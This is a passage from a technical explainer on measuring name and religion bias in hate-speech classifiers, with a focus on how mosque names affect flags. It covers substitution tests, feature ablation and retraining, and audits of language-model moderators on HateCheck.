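| … talks rubbish | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| … is a liar and a thief | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The score sensitivity is −0.02 for Oliver and +0.06 for Yusuf. The ranges for the three sentences are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.08. With only two names, each sentence's standard deviation is half its range, so the score deviation is 0.04.

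At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags only the last sentence when it contains "he" or "Oliver", but the last two when they contain "Yusuf". The label distance is 0 for Oliver and 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for Yusuf, so the average is 0.25.

In the real comments, the average range for toxicity was just over 0.10 and the deviation was about 0.02. On Reddit, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold, even though these effects on the score look small. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the sentences labelled toxic could change label when a name replaces the pronoun.

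That reading is only approximate, because label distance counts new flags as well as lost ones. In the invented case it averages 0.25, but neither name removes a flag, and the whole change is one new flag on "Yusuf talks rubbish". A team that wants to measure false positives should count new flags on harmless sentences separately.

Adding more names can widen the score range but never narrow it, so score ranges can't be compared between two studies that used different numbers of names.

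Lower original toxicity scores tended to change more, with a correlation of −0.48 between the original score and the size of the change. Names may therefore affect the scores of harmless and mildly rude posts more than those of openly abusive ones, though a low-scoring post also needs a larger increase to reach the threshold.

The names in this study belonged to famous people, so the results measure reputations more than associations with religion or ethnicity. A tester needs many ordinary names to study a group. The researchers also mention averaging a post's score over several names as a possible repair for people who can't retrain the classifier.

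### The direction of a name effect

In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) tested ordinary names from many countries. They collected 8,891 random English tweets and used named entity recognition to find people's names. They then replaced each name with a common name from a given country, keeping the apparent gender, and made 50 versions of each tweet per country. Four public classifiers labelled these versions for hate, offensive language, emotion and sentiment.

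The table shows selected results. Each figure is the percentage change in the number of tweets given that label, compared with the original tweets.

| Names from | Hate | Offensive | Anger | Negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +23.5% | +4.8% | +2.7% | +5.4% |
| United States | +22.0% | +6.1% | +4.0% | +5.0% |
| India | +10.0% | −1.6% | +8.7% | +7.9% |
| Turkey | +7.5% | −0.3% | +4.8% | +6.8% |
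| Morocco | +2.0% | −4.9% | +60.3% | +4.2% |

Moroccan names raised the anger label but not the hate label, on which British names had a much larger effect. A team therefore has to measure the direction of the effect for its own classifier and label.

Names from all 15 countries in the results, including British names, increased negative sentiment. Barriere and Cifuentes suggest that the swaps made some tweets less natural because the new names did not fit the context. Comparing countries with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the original tweets. In that comparison, the classifier labelled about 21% more tweets as hateful with British names than with Moroccan ones.

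Even this difference probably comes from very few tweets. All 15 hate figures are multiples of 0.5%, as we would expect if the classifier had labelled only four of the original tweets as hateful. With 50 versions per tweet, those four would have 200 versions, each counting for 0.5%. British names would then have raised the average number of tweets labelled as hateful from 4 to 4.94. The accompanying 0.2% fall in tweets labelled as not hateful fits this explanation, and suggests that only about 500 of the 8,891 tweets contained a name the researchers could replace. The anger figures have no such pattern, so they probably come from more tweets.

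Fewer hate labels don't necessarily benefit people with Moroccan names, because the classifier might be missing abuse aimed at them. It might instead be wrongly flagging harmless tweets about people with British names. The tweets had no human labels, so the results can't distinguish these cases.

An ordinary name can have a weaker effect than the group word it replaces. *Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025) replaced nationalities with typical first names in questions designed to elicit stereotypes from language models. On questions that did not give enough information for an answer, the error rate of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell to 68% of what it had been with nationalities.

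Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, measured how names affect embeddings by changing the people and countries in film summaries and passing the versions through 14 embedding models. The average similarity between versions of the same summary ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. They treat the whole shortfall from 1 as bias, which is too strict because a story set in another country does differ in content. The results also don't show whether such shifts would change a hate-speech classifier's decision.

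### When a swap changes the right answer

A substitution test assumes that the classifier should treat every version of a sentence alike. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that this is sometimes wrong, since "he is like Hitler" is an insult and "he is like Gandhi" is praise. They argue that averages over many sentences can still reveal bias. But their list was made up of controversial people's names, so some of the variation they measured may have been justified.

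Swapping places can also change the correct label. "Someone should burn [place] down" is a threat whether the slot contains a mosque or a shopping centre, but only the threat against the mosque is likely to be religious hate speech, so a classifier whose output changes may be working correctly. The same swap is a valid test in "The car park at [place] is full", because neither version is hateful. It can show whether the classifier gives the sentence a higher score when it names a mosque instead of a non-religious building.

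Replacing "mosque" with "church" can change a sentence's correct label. A detector of anti-Muslim hate should flag a threat against a mosque but need not flag one against a church, so only harmless sentences make valid pairs for it. A general hate-speech classifier should normally give both threats the same label. "We don't need another mosque here" is harder to label, since annotators may see hostility in it that they wouldn't see in the same remark about a church.

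Changing a single word can also make a sentence implausible. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, gives the example of a sentence about a statue of Christ in a church. Replacing only the building puts the statue of Christ in a temple, and replacing only the figure puts a statue of Vishnu in a church. Lohia's method changes related words together to avoid such mismatches.

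Some of those combined changes alter more than the group mentioned. One of Lohia's examples turns "a polite white man" into "a rude black man" and keeps the original label. If the classifier gives the second phrase a higher toxicity score, "rude" may be the reason. Lohia also reports a flip rate, the share of original texts for which at least one version changes label. This rate rises with the number of versions. If each version has an independent 5% chance of changing the label, the flip rate is 5% with one version per text and 40% with ten. Lohia treats a higher rate as a sign that the method finds more unfairness, but part of any increase may come from testing more versions.

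Versions written by a language model still need checking. *BTC-SAM* includes a swap from a Christian "Sunday school" to a Muslim "Friday school", an equivalent the researchers believe doesn't exist. They discarded 2,248 test cases in total because the swap was invalid or the sentence was unsuitable.

*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) contains two prompts for producing versions of Dutch sentences with a language model. Under the first, the model has to change the group terms and preserve the meaning. Under the second, it can also change other words as long as the toxicity stays the same. The second prompt may produce more natural sentences, but a difference in score could then come from any of the changed words.

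As a simple check, the tester can have people label each version of a sentence without seeing the others. The tester then keeps only the sets in which every version gets the same label, and gives the disputed sets to someone who knows the platform's policy.

### A matched test for places of worship

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to swap matched places of worship to test a hate-speech classifier. The nearest is *BTC-SAM*, whose automatically written sentences included places of worship and religious head coverings as indirect signs of religion. But Kardkovács and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers and a few language models. On average, 17% of their religion test cases produced a different label or a score difference above 0.2. The contribution of mosques and churches is unknown because they report only this combined figure for religion.

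A team can run its own test without much annotation. If the classifier uses a gazetteer, the test sentences must include real names from it. A made-up name such as "Elm Road Mosque" would not match the list, and the team could wrongly conclude that the list has no effect.

Each set of replacements could include a listed mosque, an unlisted mosque, a church and, where possible, a synagogue, a Hindu temple and a gurdwara. The names should be similar in length and about equally common in recent posts. Otherwise, a famous mosque might score differently from an obscure church because of news coverage in the training data. None of the names should have a second meaning that changes the sentence.

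The sentences should cover ordinary notices, news and complaints, for example:

- "The car park at [place] is full."
- "[Place] needs volunteers on Saturday."
- "The council has approved an extension to [place]."
- "Police are looking for a man who tried to burn [place]."
- "The noise from [place] kept me awake again."

These sentences work for any religion without changes. Real posts from the platform should make up a large part of the test, but they often contain other clues to religion. If a post also mentions an imam, comparing a version that keeps "imam" with one that changes it to "vicar" shows how much the result depends on that clue.

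For a general classifier, the test should also include threats, to check whether the classifier detects them equally well whichever place they name. The results for threats and harmless sentences need to stay separate, because a higher score is better for a threat but worse for a harmless sentence.

Suppose a team uses 200 harmless sentences and rotates 20 sets of names among them. The classifier flags 30 sentences (15%) with the listed mosque, 14 (7%) with the unlisted mosque and 10 (5%) with the church. The gap between the listed mosque and the church is ten points. Eight of those points are the difference between the listed and unlisted mosques. The other two are the difference between the unlisted mosque and the church, and may come from the word "mosque" or its embedding.

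Because every sentence appears in each version, the uncertainty depends on the sentences where the decision changes. If b sentences are flagged only with the listed mosque and c only with the church, out of n sentences, the gap and its approximate standard error are

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

With b = 24, c = 4 and n = 200, the gap is ten percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15. This calculation treats the sentences as independent. If one mosque accounts for most of the 24 extra flags, the interval is too narrow, and the team should examine that name before drawing a conclusion about mosques in general.

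## Removing the feature and retraining

A substitution test shows how an existing classifier reacts to a name. A team considering deleting its mosque list also needs to know how the classifier would behave without the list, including which threats it would miss. The team can test this with feature ablation, which means removing a feature, usually with retraining, and measuring what changes. The term covers several procedures, which can give opposite results for the same list.

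### Four procedures and their questions

| Procedure | Retrain? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the count | Yes | How well could the team do without the list? |
| Shuffle the count among posts | No | How much does the current classifier rely on the count itself? |
| Hide the names at prediction time | No | How much does the current classifier rely on the names by any route? |
| Train on the count alone | Yes | How much does the count reveal about the labels by itself? |

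Removing the count of listed names and places and retraining is the test closest to the team's decision about whether to keep the list. The team deletes the list, trains a new classifier on the same posts with the same settings, and tests both classifiers on the same held-back posts. The team can learn little from this comparison about how the old classifier worked, because retraining can shift the weight to other features.

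Shuffling leaves the classifier unchanged. The team randomly reassigns the mosque counts among the test posts, which breaks the link between each post and its count. As with the influence measure of Datta and colleagues, the overall effect is tiny if few posts name a mosque, so the team should look at the posts that do. Nearly all of those posts have a count of zero after the shuffle. Shuffling also creates impossible cases, such as a football post that names no mosque but has a count of three.

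The team hides the names by replacing them with neutral wording before any part of the software processes the post. This affects every feature computed from the text, including word embeddings. However, the altered sentence may read oddly, which could itself change the score.

Training on the count alone measures its association with the hateful label, but accuracy is a poor measure of that association. In the thinned training set from the earlier Bayes' rule example, about 91% of posts with a listed name are hateful, as are about 60% of posts without one. The most accurate strategy is therefore to guess "hateful" every time, which is right for 67% of posts, the same as with no feature at all. The AUC does detect the association, at 0.62 compared with 0.5 for a useless feature.

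Whichever procedure it uses, the team should record the false positive and false negative rates for each group, as in an audit, because a change in overall accuracy can't show which groups gain or lose.

### How other features take over

Suppose the toy classifier gets a third feature, a count of the word "mosque", and every listed name contains that word. If this count equals the count of listed names in every training post, the two features are interchangeable during training. Many training algorithms penalise large weights, which here would split the original weight of 1.5 evenly, giving each count 0.75. The scores stay the same, so the Ramadan timetable for three mosques still gets 0.92.

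| Change | Timetable's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| Drop the count of listed names and retrain | 0.92 |
| Shuffle the count of listed names, so that it becomes 0 | 0.56 |
| Hide the names, so that both counts become 0 | 0.12 |

After retraining, the count of the word "mosque" takes over from the list, with a weight of about 1.5, and nothing changes for the people who posted the timetable. Mosque names account for almost the whole score, but a team that had only dropped the list and retrained might conclude that the names don't matter to the classifier.

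Vidgen and Yasseri's classifier has the same kind of overlap. It represents a tweet by averaging the embeddings of its words. The software first removes very common words, so "mosque" supplies a fifth of the average if five words remain and a twentieth if twenty remain. Dropping the mosque count leaves this contribution in place, along with the location and organisation counts, which may include a mosque's full name. The overlap is partial, because the mosque count doesn't shrink in longer tweets as the word's share of the average does.

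How useful a feature seems therefore depends on which other features the classifier has. Vidgen ran early tests with naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature as separate evidence. With only the 50 hand-built features, the classifier was 50% accurate, compared with 36% for always choosing the most common of the three classes. Adding them to raw word counts raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, to 30.4%, and adding them to the embeddings lowered it from 69.1% to 65.2%.

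Vidgen attributes that fall to noise. Overlap between features is another possible cause, since naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice if two features carry it. The test with raw word counts deserves little weight, because that classifier did worse than always choosing one class. But the 14-point gain and the 4-point loss come from the same features, tweets and algorithm.

### What the mosque count contributed

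Vidgen and Yasseri's preprint allows only a rough comparison, because it gives no separate figure for the mosque count. Their support vector machine classified 72.2% of tweets correctly with embeddings alone and 74.6% with six added features, one of which was the mosque count. The abstract of the journal version, published in December 2019, gives only an overall accuracy of 77.6%. That figure refers to 300 far-right tweets labelled after training and is slightly wrong, since the classifier got 232 of them right, or 77.3%. The F1 score on those tweets was 77.6%, so the two numbers were probably mixed up.

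An appendix to Vidgen's thesis gives the separate figure for the mosque count. Adding it to the embeddings raised the score from 72.48% to 73.38%, a gain of 0.90 points. All six features together added 2.12 points. The preprint reports a wider gap of 2.43 points because its starting figure comes from embeddings trained on only a sample of the tweets, so about 0.3 points of that gap come from better embeddings rather than the added features.

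A gain of 0.90 points on 1,341 tweets means that the model classified 12 more tweets correctly. These figures come from ten-fold cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the tweets into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. The final model's accuracy ranged from 70% to 80% across the ten parts, a spread that chance alone would produce with about 134 tweets in each part.

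A 0.90-point gain can be meaningful despite that spread, because both classifiers were tested on the same tweets and a hard part is hard for both. Whether it is depends on how many tweets the mosque count corrected and how many it made wrong. If it corrected 25 and made 13 wrong, the 95% interval for the gain would just include zero, but if it corrected 12 and made none wrong, the interval would clearly exclude zero. The thesis and the preprint don't report these numbers, and they report results for each part only for the final model.

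The measured gain is probably also an overestimate because the mosque count was the best of 50 candidates. If 50 useless features each changed the result for 38 tweets at random, the luckiest would gain about 14 tweets on average, more than the mosque count did. The count was in the best set at every size, which makes pure luck less likely, but only a test on new tweets could show how much of the gain is real.

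Vidgen measured the 0.90-point gain by adding the count to embeddings alone, when no location or organisation counts could duplicate it. That gain doesn't show how much the final model's score would fall without the count. Deleting the count from that model would leave five features. The best set of five scored 74.55%, so if the search really tried every combination, the remaining five scored no more than that, and deletion would lower the score by at least 0.05 points, equivalent to less than one tweet. The published figures set no upper limit on the drop.

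These results also don't measure the effect on harmless posts. Vidgen chose the features by accuracy on three classes, so some of the 12 tweets may have moved only between weak and strong Islamophobia, which wouldn't change whether they were flagged. Accuracy could even rise while the classifier wrongly flagged many more harmless tweets that name a mosque. Suppose the count corrected 20 Islamophobic tweets but caused 8 harmless ones to be flagged, all naming a mosque. Accuracy would rise by 0.9 percentage points. If 27 of the 447 harmless tweets named a mosque, the false positive rate for those tweets would rise by 30 percentage points.

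The thinned training set makes that trade look better than it is. The full set of 4,000 annotated tweets has about seven times as many harmless ones, so the 8 mistakes would become about 56, while the number of corrections would stay at 20. Accuracy on the full set would fall by 0.9 points. An ablation should therefore use test posts in realistic proportions, or weight the results to match those proportions.

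The mosque count probably helped a little in sorting tweets from these far-right circles. This study doesn't show that the count was necessary in the final model or that it was harmless to Muslims who write about their mosques.

### Four training runs that expose the overlap

To find out whether the rest of the classifier can replace the list, a team can train it four times, twice with the mosque count and twice without it. In one run of each pair, the team also hides mosque names and the word "mosque" from the embeddings and the named entity recognition. In the run that keeps the count but hides the words, the software calculates the count before replacing the words.

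If the team replaces only mentions of mosques with "the building", that phrase becomes a new marker for mosques. So the team should replace mentions of churches, schools and shops in the same way, in both the training and the test posts.

The four runs should use the same training and test posts. Retraining shifts the scores, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 may be stricter in one run than in another. In the invented results below, the team set each run's threshold so that the classifier misses 20% of all hateful posts.

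| Run | Accuracy | False positive rate, mosque named | False positive rate, other posts about Muslims | Hateful posts about mosques missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full classifier | 93.5% | 30% | 5% | 12% |
| Count dropped | 93.5% | 27% | 5% | 13% |
| Words hidden, count kept | 93.5% | 28% | 5% | 14% |
| Count dropped and words hidden | 93.4% | 9% | 5% | 35% |

Removing the count lowers the false positive rate by only 3 points if the rest of the classifier still receives the listed words as input, but by 19 points if it doesn't. The classifier can use either the count or the words in place of the other, so deleting the list alone would barely help. Accuracy is almost the same in all four runs because so few posts name a mosque. But with both the count and the words removed, the classifier misses about a third of the hateful posts about mosques, as the last column shows.

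Other results would call for different action. The next table gives only the false positive rate for harmless posts that name a mosque.

| Full | Count dropped | Words hidden | Both | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 29% | 8% | The count causes most of the errors, so deleting the list should help. |
| 30% | 28% | 10% | 9% | The embeddings or entity counts cause most of them, and deleting the list won't help much. |
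| 30% | 20% | 19% | 9% | Each route adds errors of its own, so deleting the list solves part of the problem. |
| 30% | 29% | 29% | 28% | The cause is elsewhere, perhaps in words such as "imam", or these posts are simply harder to judge. |

About 60 harmless posts that name a mosque are enough to detect a fall from 28% to 9%. Distinguishing 30% from 27% would take thousands, but the team doesn't need that precision to see that dropping the count alone is not a solution. If training involves randomness, as it does with neural networks, each run needs to be repeated several times, and the average result matters more than the best one.

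### Removing words from a language model

A fine-tuned language model has no separate count of the word "mosques" to delete, but it can still learn to treat the word as a sign of hate. The word ranking by Kennedy and colleagues, in which "mosques" came fourth, relies on masking, which is one way to hide words at prediction time.

They also tested what happens when a model never sees certain group words. They chose 25, including "muslim", "jews", "black" and "gay", from the words with the greatest weight in a simpler classifier. To remove these words as features, they deleted them from the training and test posts and retrained the model.

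They measured detection on held-back posts from Gab by the F1 score, calculated from precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of hateful posts found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 words and assumed that none was hateful, apart from quotations. Averaged over ten training runs, the share of articles that the model correctly left unflagged rose from 78% to 90%, so false alarms more than halved. On Gab posts, the F1 score fell from 68 to 63 and recall fell from 67% to 60%, which means the model missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful posts in the test.

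Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*, largely with the original code. The table gives both sets of results, including those for Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. For Stormfront, the researchers removed only ten words and used 5,000 articles.

| Model and training posts | Articles correctly left unflagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Gab | 77.8% → 89.8% | 67.9 → 63.4 |
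| BERT, Gab, repeated | 70.5% → 84.4% | 60.1 → 57.8 |
| BERT, Stormfront | 92.3% → 92.5% | 55.4 → 54.6 |
| BERT, Stormfront, repeated | 91.9% → 93.5% | 56.5 → 55.9 |
| Word counts, Gab | 75.6% → 89.7% | 59.6 → 53.4 |
| Word counts, Stormfront | 66.8% → 81.3% | 45.2 → 43.9 |

The replication confirms the drop in false alarms for the Gab model, though from a worse starting point. It is less clear whether detection got worse, because the 2.3-point fall in the F1 score is small compared with the variation between runs. Purohit and colleagues could not reproduce two of the four claims they checked, one about training time and the other about the recall of a different remedy. They suggest their different computing setup may explain the lower Gab scores.

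For Stormfront, removing the words helped the classifier based on word counts but hardly changed the BERT model's results. A model that uses context may rely less on group words to begin with, but this evidently depends on the training posts, since the BERT model trained on Gab relied on them heavily.

Removal also looks better on the news articles than on the Gab posts. Based on the published precision and recall, the original BERT model wrongly flagged about 107 of the 1,214 harmless Gab posts (9%) both before and after the words were removed. In the repetition, the number rose from about 116 to 140. These are estimates from averages, but they show no sign that removal helped ordinary Gab users overall. It may have reduced mistakes on posts with group words and increased them on other posts, but this is a guess because Kennedy and colleagues did not publish the Gab errors by group.

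The articles were also an easy test of removal, because every one contained a word that the researchers had deleted. Both the original and the retrained model may have been unusually likely to flag harmless text. When training on Gab, the researchers gave each hateful post ten times the weight of a harmless one, which raises scores in general.

"Mosques" and "muhammad" both ranked in the top 20 but were not among the 25 words removed, so the experiment can't show what removing "mosques" would do. It also can't show whether the model relied more on "mosques" once "muslim" and "islam" were gone, because Kennedy and colleagues published no new ranking for the model trained without the words. Their other method, a training penalty on the same 25 words, moved "mosques" down 260 places even though the penalty did not cover it, so an unlisted proxy doesn't always become more important when the listed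 words become less so.

A team that removes identity terms should rank the remaining words again after retraining. If "mosque", "masjid" or "imam" has risen, the team can add it to the removal list and repeat the test, counting the missed threats each time. Kennedy and colleagues tried something similar with the word-count classifier, deleting random sets of 0 to 25 words. As they deleted more words, the classifier raised fewer false alarms on the articles but also became worse at detecting hate.

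### Necessity and sufficiency

A high place in a word ranking doesn't show whether the word is necessary for a flag or sufficient to cause one. Balkır and colleagues measure this distinction, introduced earlier, with two probabilities:

necessity = P(replacing the word removes the flag | the text contains the word and the classifier flags it)

sufficiency = P(inserting the word causes a flag | the text lacks the word and the classifier doesn't flag it)

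In the toy classifier, the threat to burn down Elm Road Mosque scores 0.79. Without the name, it scores 0.45 and is no longer flagged, so the name's necessity in that sentence is 1. If the name stays and the rest of the sentence is made harmless, the score is 0.38, so the name's sufficiency is 0. Raising the weight on mosque names from 1.5 to 2.5 leaves the necessity at 1. But a harmless sentence with one listed name now scores 0.62, so the sufficiency rises to 1 and the classifier flags every prayer notice that names a listed mosque.

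For real classifiers, Balkır and colleagues estimate the two scores with a language model that fills gaps in a sentence. To estimate the necessity of "women" in "I hate women", they blank out that word, alone or with others, let the model fill the gaps and count how often the classifier stops flagging the sentence. Versions with few changes count more. To estimate sufficiency, they keep "women", replace other words and count how often the classifier still flags the sentence, giving more weight to versions that keep little besides "women". The researchers generate about 100 versions per word.

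They replace words because deleting them often breaks the sentence, and masking them produces incomplete posts, while a fine-tuned classifier has learned from complete ones. Either change may alter the score just because the text looks strange. The gap-filling model was trained only on posts labelled harmless, because otherwise it might complete a sentence about Muslims with an insult, and the classifier would be right to flag the result.

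Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three collections of posts, using labels for hate speech in three cases and for abuse in general in the other three. They calculated the scores on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck. They then checked how many neutral or positive sentences each classifier flagged. These are the results for "Muslims":

| Training posts and labels | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
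|---|---|---|---|
| First Twitter collection, hate | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| First Twitter collection, abuse | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Second Twitter collection, hate | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Second Twitter collection, abuse | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Reddit collection, hate | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Reddit collection, abuse | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The share of harmless sentences flagged rises with sufficiency, with a correlation of about 0.95 across all twelve combinations of classifier and group. For "women", sufficiency ranged from 0.21 to 0.71 and the share flagged from 2% to 42%. The percentages are probably based on only 45 harmless sentences per group, all from templates, so the correlation may be weaker for real posts.

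Low necessity may point to a different mistake, in which the classifier reacts to hostile wording whatever the target is. The classifier trained on the first Twitter collection with abuse labels had the lowest necessity for both groups, and it flagged 37% of hostile sentences about objects, such as one about not being able to stand cauliflower. The classifier trained on Reddit posts with hate labels had the highest necessity and flagged none of these sentences. If a mosque name has low necessity, the classifier may be making the same mistake.

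A single importance score can miss these differences. SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a prediction among the words of a text, gave "Muslims" nearly the same score in two of the abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although one flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the other 22%. Their sufficiency scores were clearly different, at 0.82 and 0.41.

A team can use the two scores for a mosque list to decide which ablation is worth running. High sufficiency means the classifier may wrongly flag notices and news that name a mosque, while high necessity means it may miss threats without the names. Neither score predicts what the classifier will learn after retraining, so the team still needs the four runs before it deletes anything.

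The method also needs a small change for gazetteers. Balkır and colleagues tested the single words "women" and "Muslims", but a gazetteer entry such as "Elm Road Mosque" can have several words. If the software replaces only "Elm", the listed name is gone but "mosque" remains, and the result mixes the effect of the list with that of the word. The team should replace the whole name, then repeat the test with the name of an unlisted mosque in its place.

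## Auditing classifiers whose features cannot be seen

Feature ablation requires access to the features and the training data. A customer of a commercial moderation service has neither, and a prompted language model has no separate feature, such as a count of mosque mentions, to remove. An auditor can still choose which texts to submit and record the outputs.

Suppose the text is "The car park at Elm Road Mosque is full." The auditor can run a substitution test by swapping the mosque for a church. If the system takes instructions, the auditor can keep the sentence and change the policy, for example by adding that naming a place of worship is not a violation. If the system explains its verdicts, the auditor can compare the reasons it gives for the mosque and church versions. The auditor can also rerun the same sentences after each update.

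A hosted language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should run the test twice before an update to see how many verdicts change by chance. Suppose hardly any change, and that of 200 harmless sentences, the updated service flags 12 that it used to pass and passes 3 that it used to flag. By the earlier formula for matched sentences, the false positive rate has risen by 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 8.2.

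Such tests need few queries. Even on services that allow only one query a second, testing six versions each of 200 sentences takes 20 minutes. In their audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues also used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a mistake. That took more than a million queries and, for two of the services, two weeks of continuous requests.

### Seven groups in the same sentences

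Paul Röttger, Bertie Vidgen and colleagues released HateCheck in 2021. It consists of 3,728 short English test cases, each labelled hateful or non-hateful, in 29 categories such as threats, misspelled abuse and sentences that quote hate speech to object to it. The cases cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used HateCheck to audit four language models from Chinese developers, running the tests on 24 and 25 September 2026. They prompted each model for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a brief reason, but did not define hate speech. The models' overall balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of hateful and harmless cases labelled correctly, was between 95% and 97%.

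The main comparison uses 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, that HateCheck fills with each of the seven groups. Another 132 templates exist only for some groups. These include 81 tests of reclaimed slurs and 30 of slurs that also have an innocent meaning.

For each group g, Wang and Song calculate the excess error:

Δ_g = (1/|T|) Σ_t [ e_tg − (1/6) Σ_{h≠g} e_th ]

T is the set of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model mislabels template t when it names group g, and 0 otherwise. The auditor calculates the excess separately for hateful and harmless templates. Because every group appears in every template, the excess equals the group's error rate minus the average rate for the other six. If a model misses 9 of 100 hateful sentences about women and 1 of 100 about each other group, the excess for women is 8 percentage points. A model that misses half of the hateful sentences about every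 group has an excess of zero, so the auditor should also report the ordinary error rates.

Across all of HateCheck, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people (13 of about 125) and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Because there were only 13 errors, and 8 of them were on reclaimed slurs, the higher rate is weak evidence that the model reacts to the group word itself.

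In the 96 harmless templates shared by all groups, the excess in false positives for Black people was 3.6 points, or three to four sentences, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 7.8. Reclaimed slurs can't explain this excess, since the shared templates don't include them, but it is too small to support a firm conclusion. Across the four models, gaps in false positives mostly disappeared when sentences differed only in the group word.

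The gaps in missed hate did not vanish. The table shows the results for women.

| Model | Hateful sentences missed, of 325 | Excess false negative rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 30 | 8.3 points | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 16 | 4.4 points | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 | 1.6 points | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2 | 0.6 points | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Hy4 also had a 2.9-point excess of missed hate for immigrants. No other group, including Muslims, had a clear excess in any of the models. Röttger and colleagues found a similar weakness on women in 2021, when fine-tuned BERT classifiers made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

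### Comparing reasons and changing the instruction

Hy4's stated reasons suggest that it tends to treat hostility toward women as personal rather than as an attack on a group. It described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. In 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women, its stated reason was that the sentence didn't target a group or that the hostility was personal, while its reason for a correctly labelled version of the template referred to a protected group. DeepSeek showed the same contrast in 9 of 16 templates.

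A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. It is still useful to an auditor, because moderators may act on it and because it suggests what to test next. In this case, an auditor could test whether Hy4 does better when the sentence says "all women" instead of "women like you".

The swap may also change the meaning slightly. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a characteristic. Someone could reasonably read a threat to murder "that woman" as personal, but suspect hatred of a group if the threat were to murder "that trans person". But this doesn't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

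Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the excess for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. The definition may have helped a little, though either drop could be due to chance.

The definition had a clearer effect on immigrants. It lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 now missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before. The reason given in its output was that the definition did not include immigrants. The excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A policy's list of groups can therefore fail in the same way as a lexicon with missing entries, so an auditor should test the platform's actual wording on every group it is meant to cover.

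Some apparent mistakes also come from how hate speech is defined. All four models mislabelled the same 26 HateCheck cases, about ten times as many as independent errors would produce. In 24 of these, the models labelled as hate speech abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck doesn't treat as protected, such as "You are human garbage." A platform that bans all personal abuse might prefer the models' labels. An auditor who uses several models to check one another would not notice the difference in definition, because the models agree.

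In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) varied the instruction on harder material, 300 real posts that each contained one of three slurs used against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers tested four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective as a baseline.

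No system agreed well with the communities. Agreement scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance, and were lowest for the slur against Black people. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers designed it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, so this result is better evidence of how it performs on social media than of how it performs at its intended job.

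Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use raised the F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts in four systems and lowered it in two. Google's ShieldGemma gained the most, rising from 0.45 to 0.64. However, ShieldGemma's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the definitions may also let more attacks through. WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 could not use the definitions because their policies were not part of the prompt in this test.

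Agreement was low partly because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt didn't tell the models to assume this. Most of the systems are also old by the standards of late 2026. The general-purpose ones included GPT-4o and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

### Why the commercial services looked more biased

Hartmann and colleagues found much more evidence that group words raise scores. Between March and August 2024, they tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective. For their substitution test, they made 34 pairs of words for minority and majority groups. They used these words in about 25,700 sentence pairs from the templates of Dixon and colleagues and 9,200 from a collection of real posts.

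Words for most minorities raised the scores, though often only slightly. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised them the most, and the word "gay" alone added 0.24 on average. Words for Latino people tended to lower the scores. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

Several differences between the two studies could explain why Wang and Song found so little over-flagging. The tests were two years apart. The commercial services were ready-made classifiers with fixed categories, whereas Wang and Song prompted general-purpose language models. Hartmann and colleagues also measured changes in scores, which do not always change a verdict. Neither study tested the other's systems, so the results don't show how much each difference matters.

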